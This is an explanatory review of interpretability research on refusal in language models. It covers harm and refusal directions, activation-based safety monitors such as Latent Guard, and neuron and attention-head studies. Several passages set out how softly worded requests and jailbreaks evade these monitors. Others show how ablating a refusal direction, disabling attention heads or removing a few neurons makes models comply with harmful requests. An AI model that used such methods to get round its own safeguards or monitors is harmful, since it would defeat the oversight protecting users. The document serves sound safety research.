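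Other studies measure the angle between the harm and refusal directions by its cosine, which is 1 when the directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. Zhao and colleagues report about 0.1 for Llama 2, while Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, reports 0.16 for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports values no higher than 0.10 at any layer of a multilingual model. These low values show that the two directions differ, but not that they are independent, because the model could still compute its refusal from the harm signal.

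### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues turned the harm signal into a monitor called Latent Guard. It compares a new prompt with the average activation for harmful prompts and the average for harmless ones, using cosines:

score = average over layers of [cos(h, harmful average) − cos(h, harmless average)]

If the score is zero or higher, Latent Guard flags the prompt, and the developer could cut off the reply. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the harmful average was (3, 1), the harmless average was (1, 1), and a new prompt gave (4, 2). The new prompt's cosine is about 0.990 with the harmful average and 0.949 with the harmless one, so the score for that layer is 0.041. Latent Guard would flag the prompt if the other layers gave similar results.

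The method needs only about 100 examples of each kind and uses activations the model already computes. On persuasive prompts that Qwen2, a model from Alibaba, had failed to refuse, Latent Guard classified 75% correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier from Meta. However, all these prompts were harmful, so flagging every prompt would have scored 100%. Zhao and colleagues also tested harmless requests that models had wrongly refused, but a fairer test would use the same persuasive framing for harmful and harmless requests.

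### Separating a harm judgment from a refusal plan

Mishra and colleagues tested whether monitors of this kind give independent information about harm. They treat the score of any monitor built on a model as a mixture:

score = a × (harm judgment) + b × (refusal plan) + noise

The harm judgment depends on the request's topic, what it asks for and its context. The refusal plan is the model's tendency to refuse. If b, the refusal plan's weight in the score, is large, the monitor may do well on ordinary tests but fail on jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that makes refusal less likely also lowers the score. Nobody can work out b and the harm judgment's weight, a, from the score alone, since the model forms its plan from many of the same features as its judgment.

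The study avoids this problem by comparing models. It covers 15 open-weight models from Meta, Alibaba, Google and the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), with up to 32 billion parameters. Mishra and colleagues tested 19 kinds of reader, including versions of Latent Guard, trained probes and refusal directions, at each of the two token positions, for a total of 38 readers.

A high score on prompts that a model refuses doesn't prove that the reader detects the model's plan, because obviously dangerous prompts get high scores and most models refuse them. So the researchers looked at prompts on which two models disagree. Suppose that model A refuses two prompts that B answers, and B refuses two that A answers:

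| Prompt | Refused by | A's score | B's score, if shared with A | B's score, if it tracks B's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A only | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 2 | A only | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | B only | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 4 | B only | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

There are four ways to pair a prompt that A refused with one that A answered. In three of them, A's score is higher for the refused prompt, so A's scores predict A's refusals with an AUROC of 0.75. If B has the same scores, they predict B's refusals with an AUROC of only 0.25, since B refused exactly the prompts that A answered. With the scores in the last column, B's figure is also 0.75. The disagreement statistic adds the two figures and subtracts 1:

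Π = (AUROC of A's scores for A's refusals) + (AUROC of B's scores for B's refusals) − 1

With shared scores, Π is 0.75 + 0.25 − 1 = 0. With the last column, it is 0.75 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.5. A text-only classifier always gets 0, however well it detects harm, because it gives both models the same scores. For comparison, Mishra and colleagues calculated Π for the probability that a model's first word begins a refusal, which comes directly from the model's output. They got 0.45 on their main set of 1,048 prompts.

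On those prompts, Latent Guard's median Π was 0.04 at the last instruction token and 0.23 at the last template token. On a second set of reworded prompts, the figures were 0.05 and 0.42. The separation Zhao and colleagues described therefore appears across many models under a different test. At the last template token, the model's decision began to affect the score about 40% to 50% of the way through the layers. Cao and colleagues found a similar transition, with weakened and intact models diverging between 30% and 69% of the way through.

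A low Π doesn't guarantee a pure harm judgment, because a refusal plan that all the models shared would also give a Π of 0. But any two models disagreed on at least 115 prompts, so their plans were far from identical.

### Catching harm at the same false-alarm rate

A monitor that is independent of refusal is useful only if it also detects harm. Almost every detector in the study, including the text-only classifiers, detected harm nearly perfectly on familiar prompts. Mishra and colleagues therefore used 2,248 prompts reworded to be misleading. Harmful requests were written in slang, misspelled, or placed inside persuasive arguments or jailbreaks. Some harmless requests were placed inside the same kinds of jailbreak, and others contained alarming words, such as a request for a plan to "assassinate procrastination".

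A monitor can catch more harmful prompts just by flagging more prompts overall. To control for this, the researchers counted how many of the 536 harmless prompts each model refused, typically about 24, and set the monitor's cut-off so that it flagged the same number of harmless prompts. They then compared how many of the 1,712 harmful prompts the monitor flagged with how many the model refused.

The table gives medians over the 15 models. The original Latent Guard was trained on about 200 examples, while the linear probe and the two text classifiers not specialised for safety were all trained on the same 4,000 examples.

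| Detector | What it reads | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | Its reply | – | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard, original version | Last instruction token | 0.62 | 22.5% |
| Linear probe | Last instruction token | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| Word-frequency classifier | Text | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Sentence-embedding classifier | Text | 0.79 | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 0.81 | 39.5% |
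| Latent Guard, original version | Last template token | 0.78 | 43.9% |

At the last instruction token, Latent Guard had a lower AUROC than the word-frequency classifier in every model. Giving it all 4,000 examples raised its AUROC only to 0.65. The linear probe did much better, but only about as well as a classifier that used general-purpose sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a small, separate network computes from the text. So the signal that is independent of refusal seems real, but most of it is available without using the model's activations.

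The reader at the last template token caught 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for refusal, though the median improvement within a model was smaller, at 7.4 points. Any gain over refusal must come from harmful prompts that counted as answered. A typical model refused 32 of every 100 harmful prompts. The reader flagged about 30 of those, and about 12 of the 68 that counted as answered. It would be a valuable safeguard if it flagged those 12 by detecting harm that didn't affect the model's response.

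Many of those 68 weren't really answered. A program counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. When asked for insulting statistics about blondes, Qwen3 8B said that no credible evidence existed, and the program counted this as an answer. An outside language model checked 135 replies counted as answers and found harmful help in only 13. So part of the reader's apparent advantage over the model comes from the phrase list misclassifying replies. The check covered "answered" prompts in general, though, and the model fully complied with some that the reader flagged.

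Two other results suggest that the gain comes from the refusal plan. First, readers built as refusal directions caught 40% to 45% of harmful prompts, about as many as Latent Guard at that position. Second, more training on harm made the linear probe worse. With 100 examples per class it beat refusal by 8.2 points, but with 2,000 it fell 2.5 points behind, and its Π dropped from 0.25 to 0.12. The extra training should have improved a harm detector, but it seems to have pulled the probe away from the refusal signal that had made it effective.

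The same split appeared across all 38 readers. Those with a Π of 0.25 or more beat the models' refusals by 4 to 10 points, and those at 0.18 or below gained at most 3. A reader that copies refusal can still outperform it because the reader gives a continuous score. It can detect a strong tendency to refuse even when the model doesn't refuse, but it will miss a harmful request that the model shows no tendency to refuse. For example, Gemma 3 12B explained how people fabricate invoices when the request was presented as fraud prevention. Latent Guard missed this prompt at both positions, as did the linear probe and Llama Guard 3.

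On persuasive prompts, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than the sentence-embedding classifier's, and the probe did better in all 15 models. When the researchers set the cut-off using only harmless prompts with alarming words, the probe caught 47 percentage points more harmful requests than refusal did, while a text classifier trained on the same examples caught about 3 points more. The models' activations evidently contained useful information that the embeddings did not. But at that cut-off, the probe also flagged 59% of the harmless requests with jailbreak wrapping, while the models refused 4% of them.

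These results don't rule out a better internal monitor. The fairly simple readers that Mishra and colleagues tested at two positions could have missed a harm judgment spread over several tokens. Better detection from the text was possible, since a hosted commercial classifier called Jev caught 66.8% of the harmful prompts at the same false-alarm rate.

### Requests that the model would answer

In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) argues that developers should judge monitors on the requests that the model would otherwise answer, because catching a request that it would refuse anyway adds little. The study used 647 harmful requests, each in an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. Gemma 4 31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones at least once in eight attempts. Softer wording made 344 requests answerable, and 297 of these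 still led to at least one reply that two automatic graders both rated harmful when they compared it with the original request.

Karne set seven monitors to flag 1% of ordinary conversations. On the indirect versions, the monitors caught refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as answered ones. Latent Guard caught 66% of the requests the model refused and 24% of those it answered, and two trained probes showed a slightly larger gap. Combining monitors barely helped, because they tended to miss the same requests.

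The harm signal at the last instruction token weakened as the wording became softer. Karne measured it in standard deviations of the signal for ordinary prompts. Averages ranged from 1.2 to 1.5 for answered requests and from 3.1 to 4.9 for refused requests. Latent Guard's cut-off was 2.1, so the typical answered request fell below it.

This gives less reason to hope that models compute a reliable harm judgment and then ignore it. Cao and colleagues changed the model while keeping the requests the same, which weakened refusal but left the harm signal at the request intact. When Karne reworded the requests to a single unchanged model, the harm signal fell along with refusal. A monitor that reads this signal may therefore help after further training has damaged a model's refusals, but do much less against a user who asks politely.

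Training on different wordings can reduce the problem, at least in monitors that read text. Karne trained Qwen3Guard, a text classifier, on all three versions of the harmful requests, and its catch rate on indirect requests that the model would answer rose from 24% to 98%. But it also flagged 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording. When Karne also trained it on harmless requests at the same three levels of bluntness, false alarms on indirect wording fell to 1.1% and the catch rate was still 89%. Karne did not try this training on probes, but the linear probe's success with persuasive prompts suggests that more varied examples could help probes too.

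## Whether refusal runs along one direction or several

A probe can detect a refusal plan, but researchers have to change the activations to test whether the plan causes the refusal. The best-known experiment of this kind found a single direction that controlled refusal in each of 13 models, which suggests a central mechanism. Later studies found several directions that control refusal, and found that models still refused some requests after researchers removed a safety-related direction.

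### One direction in each of 13 models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless requests at every layer and at every template token after the request, which would give 160 candidate directions for a model with 32 layers and five such tokens. They tested the candidates on separate prompts and kept the one that worked best. Removing it had to stop refusals of harmful requests, adding it had to cause refusals of harmless ones, and the model's other behaviour had to stay much the same.

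They then tried the chosen direction on 100 new harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. The models normally refused nearly all the harmful requests, but refused far fewer with the direction removed. With the direction added, the models refused harmless requests too. For example, Gemma 7B, a Google model, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

These results made the direction look like a central mechanism of refusal. It was both necessary and sufficient for refusal under the tested conditions, and the pattern held across five model families. In Qwen 1.8B, activations along the direction also fell when a jailbreak suppressed refusal, without anyone editing them. The jailbreak, a nonsense string, lowered them to about the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left them high. This test covered only one jailbreak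 string in one model.

The experiment gives less evidence about where in the network refusal comes from. Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer and token position, so the result would be the same whether one attention head wrote the signal or a thousand did. Choosing the best candidate also shows that at least one direction works, but doesn't rule out others. They describe the paper as "more of an existence proof" and acknowledge that the direction could represent harm or danger rather than refusal.

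### Cones of directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of taking a difference in means. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, their directions controlled refusal about as well as the difference in means, or better, and had fewer side effects. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, removing the difference in means lowered Gemma 2 9B's score from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing the optimised direction lowered it only to 56.7. The difference in means therefore seems to include information that isn't needed for refusal.

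The researchers also looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal. They described each region as a cone, which contains every mixture of some basis directions b with weights λ that are zero or positive:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0

If the basis directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8). Adding (0.6, −0.8) would increase refusal along the first basis direction and reduce it along the second. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested. They sampled 256 directions from each cone, and some directions from the larger cones worked poorly, especially in small models.

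A cone doesn't prove that a model has several refusal mechanisms. Its basis directions are perpendicular, so removing one doesn't immediately change the amount of another, but later layers can mix them. When researchers removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions from Gemma 2 2B, the other weakened in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions pass if removing either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer.

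They found several directions that nearly met this standard and still affected refusal, although each new one had a weaker effect. In Gemma 2 2B, refusals kept falling as they removed more of these directions together, and removing four reduced refusals more than removing the difference-in-means direction did. This is good evidence for more than one route to refusal, because removing a second copy of the same signal should have little effect. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers worked no better than removing one.

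Optimisation may also find directions that can control refusal but that the model rarely uses. To address this, the researchers found input text that suppressed one of the independent directions and got the model to answer 36% of harmful requests. But they optimised the text to do this, so ordinary prompts may not have the same effect. They also trained all the directions towards the same target replies, which they generated using the difference in means.

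One direction can still be enough to control refusal, even when there are several to choose from. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) compared interventions using one to five dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. For harmful requests, using more than one dimension added little, and different methods found distinct directions that worked about equally well. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) also found multi-dimensional refusal subspaces, including in Qwen 3 models that reason before they answer.

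### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline harmless requests, for example when a question lacks necessary information. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six categories concerned safety or policy, such as hate speech, crime and unqualified professional advice. Four covered requests that were incomplete, had no definite answer, exceeded the model's abilities or treated it as a human. The eleventh used the XSTest benchmark.

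In Gemma, the directions for different categories typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other. The lowest was −0.06, between incomplete requests and XSTest, and the highest was 0.92, between hate speech and crime. Random variation in the prompts can't explain most of these differences, since directions computed from separate samples of the same category had average cosines of at least 0.95. Differences in topic could explain some of them, because most categories used the same pool of harmless prompts for comparison.

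Steering with these directions had much more uniform effects. Joad and colleagues used a test set on which each model normally refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. At the main steering strength, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of each kind. But refusal rates that high leave little room for the directions to differ.

The directions differed more clearly when Gemma was steered less strongly. At 60% of the main strength, refusals of harmless prompts ranged from 47% with the direction for incomplete requests to 100% with those for crime, hate speech and professional advice. Much of this variation seems to reflect how potent each direction is. A general safety direction at half the strength produced refusal rates of 97% on harmful prompts and 59% on harmless ones, fairly similar to the 94% and 47% produced by the direction for incomplete requests. Qwen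 was an exception to the overall pattern, because the direction for incomplete requests barely changed its refusal rates even at the main strength.

The directions also changed the reasons models gave for refusing. When steered with the direction for requests that treat it as human, Gemma cited its own limitations in all sampled refusals of harmful requests. With the crime direction, it cited safety or ethics in 88% of refusals. The pattern was weaker in Llama and Qwen, which most often cited safety even with the first direction.

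Removing a safety direction left many non-safety refusals in place. Before the removal, Gemma refused all 47 test prompts in each category. Afterwards, it refused 0–15% in the six safety categories and XSTest, but 34–45% in the four non-safety categories. The safety direction therefore contributed to most non-safety refusals, but some didn't depend on it. Llama and Qwen also kept refusing many non-safety prompts, but the test prompts were selected using Gemma's refusals, so the results for those two models aren't a true before-and-after comparison.

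The effect of removing a direction depended heavily on the prompts used to compute it. In a separate test on Gemma, removing one direction ended 1.8% of refusals, while removing another, computed from a different selection of the same dataset, ended 75.8%. So if removing one category's direction has little effect, that is only weak evidence that the category has its own mechanism.

This also matters for a mixed direction, built from all 11 categories in rotation, that the paper presents as evidence of a shared core. The main table lists this direction as ending 70% to 87% of refusals, depending on the model. In the detailed results, those figures come from other selections of prompts, and the rotating mixtures averaged only 27% to 46%.

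### How many representations can share one control

Joad and colleagues looked for an explanation with sparse autoencoders, which are secondary networks that split a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each category, they ranked features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. At one layer of Gemma, 893 features appeared in the top 1,000 for all 11 categories. The rest ranked that high for only some categories, and some of them seemed to reflect a particular topic or style of refusal.

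The figure of 893 may overstate the overlap. The autoencoder has 16,384 features, and most are inactive at any one token. If fewer than 1,000 features distinguish refused prompts from answered ones, the rest of each list consists of features that don't separate the two groups, and the same ones could appear in every list. A steering test gives better evidence that the top features affect refusal. Adding a combination of ten top-ranked features increased refusal in Gemma, while random features had much weaker effects.

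A model with a shared refusal signal could produce most of these results. Suppose that the first of three numbers in its activations controls refusal, while the other two carry the reason:

| Request | Refusal | Danger | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dangerous | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Incomplete | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The difference in means is (2, 2, 0) for dangerous requests and (2, 0, 2) for incomplete ones. Their cosine is 4/8 = 0.5, which is typical of the values Joad and colleagues found. Adding either direction to an ordinary request raises the first number to 2, so either one causes refusal. The other two numbers could lead the model to give different reasons for refusing.

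Removing the danger direction from a dangerous request gives (0, 0, 0), which ends the refusal. Removing it from an incomplete request gives (1, −1, 2), which halves the refusal signal, so the model might stop refusing some incomplete requests but not others. This resembles the ablation result in Gemma.

Refusals that survive an ablation don't prove that a second mechanism exists, because they may depend on what is left of a shared signal. A better test would remove only the part that the directions have in common. If some refusals survived that, the model would probably have a second mechanism.

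### What skipping a layer can show

A July 2026 replication of the single-direction experiment, on Llama 3.1 8B, examined whether refusal depends on a particular layer. The experimenter first identified layer 12 as the "master" layer, meaning the one whose direction had the largest effect, and then compared three interventions:

- removing layer 12's direction at every layer
- removing each layer's own direction at that layer
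- doing the same at every layer except layer 12

According to an automatic check, the model stopped refusing 97, 97 and 98 of 100 harmful requests, respectively. Skipping the master layer had made no difference. The experimenter concluded that refusal is redundant across layers and that no single layer is necessary.

But the result would be much the same if layer 12 were the only source of refusal. Whatever layer 12 adds to the residual stream is still there at layer 13. If the two layers' refusal directions are similar, the intervention at layer 13 removes most of what the experimenter left in place at layer 12, so little of it reaches later layers.

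Directions in neighbouring layers tend to be similar. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) reports cosines of 0.88 to 0.90 between the directions for a mathematical concept in adjacent layers. Made-up concepts gave the same values, which suggests the similarity comes from the residual stream rather than the concepts. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) found that the activations in some neighbouring layers were more than 95% similar. Neither result concerns refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B, but that model also has a residual stream, so its refusal directions may be similar in neighbouring layers too.

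Suppose layer 12 leaves a refusal signal of 10 along its own direction, which has a cosine of 0.9 with layer 13's. Removing layer 13's direction takes away 0.9 × 10 = 9 units along that direction. Along layer 12's direction, the signal falls by 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, to 1.9. Removing the next few layers' directions would take away most of the rest.

The experiment therefore can't distinguish a single source from many. A test that removes only what layer 12 itself writes could do so:

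| Intervention | Final signal if only layer 12 writes it | Final signal if ten layers write equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Remove the signal at every layer | 0 | 0 |
| Remove it at every layer except 12 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Remove only layer 12's own contribution | 0 | 9 |

Real layers might compensate for the missing contribution, which would itself be evidence of redundancy.

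The experimenter also measured how strongly the model's first word leaned towards refusal. Using layer 12's direction at every layer lowered this score to −3.67, compared with −0.98 when using each layer's own direction and −0.96 when the experimenter skipped layer 12. Layer 12 therefore seems to be a good place to measure the refusal direction, but the signal may still come from elsewhere.

### Models that reason before they answer

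A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before its final answer, so it can also carry a refusal forward as text. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) computed separate refusal directions from the end of the prompt and from the chain of thought. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tested how activations and text interact in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model. It normally refused all 100 of their harmful requests. They steered it away from refusal and varied what happened to its reasoning:

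| Steering while writing the answer | Chain of thought | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original | 39% |
| Yes | Removed | 70% |
| Yes | Rewritten under steering | 94% |
| No | Rewritten under steering | 48% |

The steering direction in the table came from the end of the request. A direction from the end of the chain of thought did slightly better with the original reasoning, at 43%.

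The last row gives the clearest evidence that the text matters. When only the chain of thought changed, the model answered nearly half the requests. It still refused the rest, so the new text didn't override everything in the activations.

Yang and colleagues also conclude that the original reasoning strengthens refusal, because removing it raised the share of answered requests from 39% to 70%. But none of their conditions removed the reasoning without also steering the model. A model trained to reason first might refuse less often when it can't do so, even without steering, so some of the 31-point increase may be unrelated to the content of the original reasoning.

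The model can use its written reasoning only by processing it into activations, so text and activations aren't separate places in the network. Those activations then influence the answer through the residual stream. An intervention on the activations can briefly suppress refusal, but the written reasoning can then bring it back. The study covers one small model, so other reasoning models may depend more or less on their written reasoning.

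### A search for a separate safety subspace

If safety had its own directions, a developer might be able to protect them while training a model for a new task. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. They ran three experiments on the models' weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and one on activations.

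In one study, researchers compared each model's weights before and after alignment training to find the directions in which they had changed most. They then trained the aligned models further, either on 20,000 maths problems or on 4,000 harmful questions and answers. Keeping only the part of the new weight change that lay along the alignment directions preserved more of the training's effect than keeping random parts did. This was true of both maths skill and harmfulness, so the directions seem to matter for learning in general.

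In the second experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful data. They then removed the part of the weight changes that lay along the alignment directions, hoping to reduce harmful behaviour while preserving maths ability. Both fell together, so using this filter to make the model safer would have meant losing much of what it had learned.

The other two experiments measured how much two subspaces overlap. A subspace is the set of all mixtures of some basis directions, which are at right angles to each other. If the two subspaces have k and m dimensions,

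overlap = (sum of squared cosines between every pair of basis directions, one from each subspace) / (the smaller of k and m)

The overlap score is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for completely perpendicular ones. Two random 100-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space have an expected overlap of about 0.02.

The weight changes from harmful training overlapped most with those from maths training. If safety had its own subspace, they should have overlapped most with those from alignment training, because harmful training and alignment training affect safety in opposite ways. The activations showed no separate safety subspace either. In some models, activations from a set of maths prompts overlapped more with those from one of two sets of harmful prompts than the two harmful sets did with each other.

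The paper concludes that safety isn't linearly separable in these models, but overlap is a poor test of that. In the earlier two-dimensional example, harmful prompts averaged (3, 1) and harmless ones averaged (1, 1). If both groups vary in both numbers, they occupy the same subspace and have an overlap of 1, but a probe could still separate them using the first number.

A direction that matters for refusal can also have little effect on the overlap score. Two 100-dimensional subspaces that share 99 directions and differ completely in the last one have an overlap of 0.99, yet the direction they don't share could control refusal. The study therefore doesn't contradict Arditi and colleagues, but its weight experiments are good reason to doubt that developers can preserve safety by filtering out a few directions during later training.

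Counting dimensions also doesn't show how many directions control refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that it took more directions to account for 80% of the variation in activations for wrongly refused harmless requests than for harmful ones, but some of that variation may come from the range of topics in the requests.

### Where the findings conflict

The studies disagree most clearly about whether safety refusals and other refusals share a direction. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared refusals caused by missing knowledge with refusals of unsafe requests. The direction for each type had a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto a common direction. If the common direction lies midway between the two, the cosine between them is 0.69 to 0.81 (2 × 0.92² − 1 to 2 × 0.95² − 1). In Gemma, Joad and colleagues found cosines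 of only 0.30 to 0.69 between the refusal direction for requests beyond the model's abilities and those for the safety and policy categories.

The choice of control prompts may explain part of the gap. The first study matched each type of refused prompt with its own controls, which should cancel much of the effect of topic, while Joad and colleagues mostly used one shared pool of harmless prompts. But the studies also used different models and kinds of refusal, and similarity can be low even between two non-safety categories. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between the directions for ambiguous questions and missing knowledge in Qwen3 4B. Running both sets of controls on the same model would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of controls.

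Refusals that follow an instruction are harder to explain with a single mechanism. Wang, Miehling and colleagues told models to refuse every request and then asked harmless questions. Removing the safety directions did little to stop these refusals, although it worked well against refusals of harmful requests. A model can therefore refuse without relying on the directions that control its safety refusals.

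The researchers also tried to find directions for refusal in general. Removing up to five of them had little effect in Llama and made Qwen's replies incoherent. They computed these directions by comparing finished refusals with finished answers, so the directions may describe text already written rather than the decision to refuse. The failure is therefore weak evidence that refusal on instruction needs more than five dimensions.

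Other apparent conflicts arise because the studies addressed different questions. Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction is enough to control refusals of harmful requests, and Wollschläger and colleagues showed that other directions can control them too. Joad and colleagues found that different kinds of refusal can have different directions with similar effects. None of these studies establishes how many attention heads or neurons produce the refusal signal.

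## Which attention heads and neurons carry safety behaviour

To find the attention heads and neurons that produce the refusal signal, researchers rank them by importance, change the top-ranked ones and check the model's replies. Such studies have traced safety behaviour to a single head, to 50 neurons and to 20,000 neurons, at quite different depths in the network. They disagree largely because they use different measures of importance.

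### The claims of 2024

In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) disabled attention heads one at a time. For each harmful request, they measured how much this changed the model's probabilities for the next token, and they ranked the heads by the size of the change. The measure doesn't record the direction of the change, but they assumed it would usually be away from refusal, because the model normally refuses these requests.

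Disabling the top-ranked head for each request raised the share of harmful requests that Llama 2 7B answered from 4% to 64%, while altering about 0.006% of the model's weights. In Vicuna 7B, the share rose from 27% to 55%. The top head could differ between requests, so these figures don't show that one head controls refusal in general. A second ranking covered a whole set of harmful requests at once, and disabling its top head raised the share to 72%, which is better evidence for that claim.

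Zhou and colleagues disabled heads in two ways. They either shrank a head's output almost to zero or made the head attend equally to all earlier tokens, so that it output an average of them. Averaging damaged safety much more. If refusal depended only on the head's usual signal, shrinking the output should have done just as much damage. Part of the effect may therefore come from the unusual average that the head adds to the residual stream, the kind of side effect that Rai and colleagues warn about.

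Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, ran models from before and after safety training on the same text and ranked neurons by how much their activations differed. As the earlier version wrote replies, they replaced the activations of its top-ranked neurons at every token with those from the safety-trained version. Replacing the activations of about 20,000 neurons (2.9% to 5.7% of the total, depending on the model) recovered more than 90% of the safety-trained version's score from an automatic grader. Doing the same with random neurons from the same layers had no effect.

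The 90% figure depends on the test and the calculation. The patch recovered 81% to 102% of the difference between the two versions' scores on the main test and 71% to 82% on HarmBench.

The training method also limits what the experiment can show. Chen and colleagues used a form of safety training that could only rescale neuron activations and left the attention weights unchanged, so the whole difference between the two versions had to come from neurons. The informative finding is that a few percent of the neurons account for most of that difference. The result doesn't show that neurons matter more than attention heads in a model whose training could change both.

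### Perturbation probing, step by step

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, looked for much smaller sets of neurons. Before a model writes its first token, it gives every possible token a score, called a logit. The method averages the scores of a few tokens that usually begin a refusal, such as "I" and "Sorry", and of a few that begin an answer, such as "Sure" and "Here". The difference is the logit gap:

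F = (average score of refusal tokens) − (average score of compliance tokens)

A positive gap predicts a refusal. In three model families, the sign of the gap matched the actual reply on 94% to 100% of harmful prompts.

The model computes these scores from the residual stream after the last layer, so the gap measures how far the stream points along one fixed direction. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the stream. The dot product of that vector with the gap's direction is the neuron's structural coupling, c. It gives the change in the gap per unit of activation and depends only on the weights.

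The next step is to run each harmful prompt twice, once as written and once with letters swapped inside the dangerous word, so that "methamphetamine" becomes "metahmphetamine". A person can still read the word, but the model splits it into different tokens and reacts to it less strongly. The importance of a neuron is

I = c × (activation on the scrambled prompt − activation on the original prompt)

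A neuron scores highly only if its activation responds to the change and can affect the gap. A neuron whose activation changes by 20 but whose coupling is zero would score zero.

Suppose that two neurons, A and B, have couplings of 0.5 and −0.5. Each cell for a neuron shows its activation and then its contribution to the gap:

| Prompt | Neuron A | Neuron B | Rest of the model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
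| Harmful, original | 8, adds 4 | −4, adds 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Harmful, scrambled | 2, adds 1 | −2, adds 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Harmless | 0, adds 0 | 0, adds 0 | −3 | −3 |

A's importance is 0.5 × (2 − 8) = −3, and B's is −0.5 × (−2 + 4) = −1. They add up to −4, which is the change in the gap from 7 to 3. B's coupling and activation are both negative, so their product is positive and B promotes refusal.

Liu and colleagues then test the top-ranked neurons in three ways:

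- Ablation sets both activations to zero on the original prompt. The gap falls from 7 to 1, so the neurons were necessary for most of it.
- Patching copies the activations 8 and −4 into the harmless prompt. The gap rises from −3 to 3, which predicts a refusal.
- Restoration puts 8 and −4 back into the scrambled prompt. The gap returns from 3 to 7, so these two neurons explain the whole effect of the scrambling.

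The researchers used 16 harmful prompts to choose 50 of Qwen3 4B's 350,208 neurons. Ablating them reduced the gap by 64% on those prompts and by 57% on 200 new ones, while ablating 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%. Patching accounted for 89.5% of the gap and made the model refuse all six harmless requests in the test. Restoration recovered 107.7% of the original gap, slightly more than the scrambling had removed.

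### The wording of a refusal and the decision to refuse

Ablating the 50 neurons changed the form of 80% of Qwen3 4B's replies to 520 harmful requests, but only three replies counted as harmful compliance, and all three contained disclaimers. In 57% of cases, a stock refusal became a warning. For example, when asked how to hack into a government database, the model no longer said it was unable to assist, but explained that hacking is illegal and can lead to prison.

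Removing the 50 neurons can remove the usual opening of a refusal but leave the information that leads the model to refuse, because the model chooses its reply one token at a time. The neurons were ranked only by their effect on the first token, and most are in the last fifth of the layers. By that depth, earlier layers have already added information about the request to the residual stream. Without the neurons, "I" gets a lower score and the reply may begin with "Hacking" instead, but the information that hacking is illegal can still affect the words that follow.

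Liu and colleagues found ten neurons in Qwen3.5 2B that help the model correct false claims. Removing them changed the opening of one reply from "No" to "Yes", so the model agreed that London was the capital of France. The model still had the correct fact, because the rest of the reply gave London as the capital of the United Kingdom and Paris as the capital of France.

The wording of a reply can affect whether a model refuses, because the model has to continue from what it has already written, and a reply that begins "I can" is likely to continue very differently from one that begins "I can't". In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers looked for the neurons behind each of the first four tokens of a refusal. When they removed the neurons behind the "'t" in "can't", the model complied with 14 of 16 harmful prompts.

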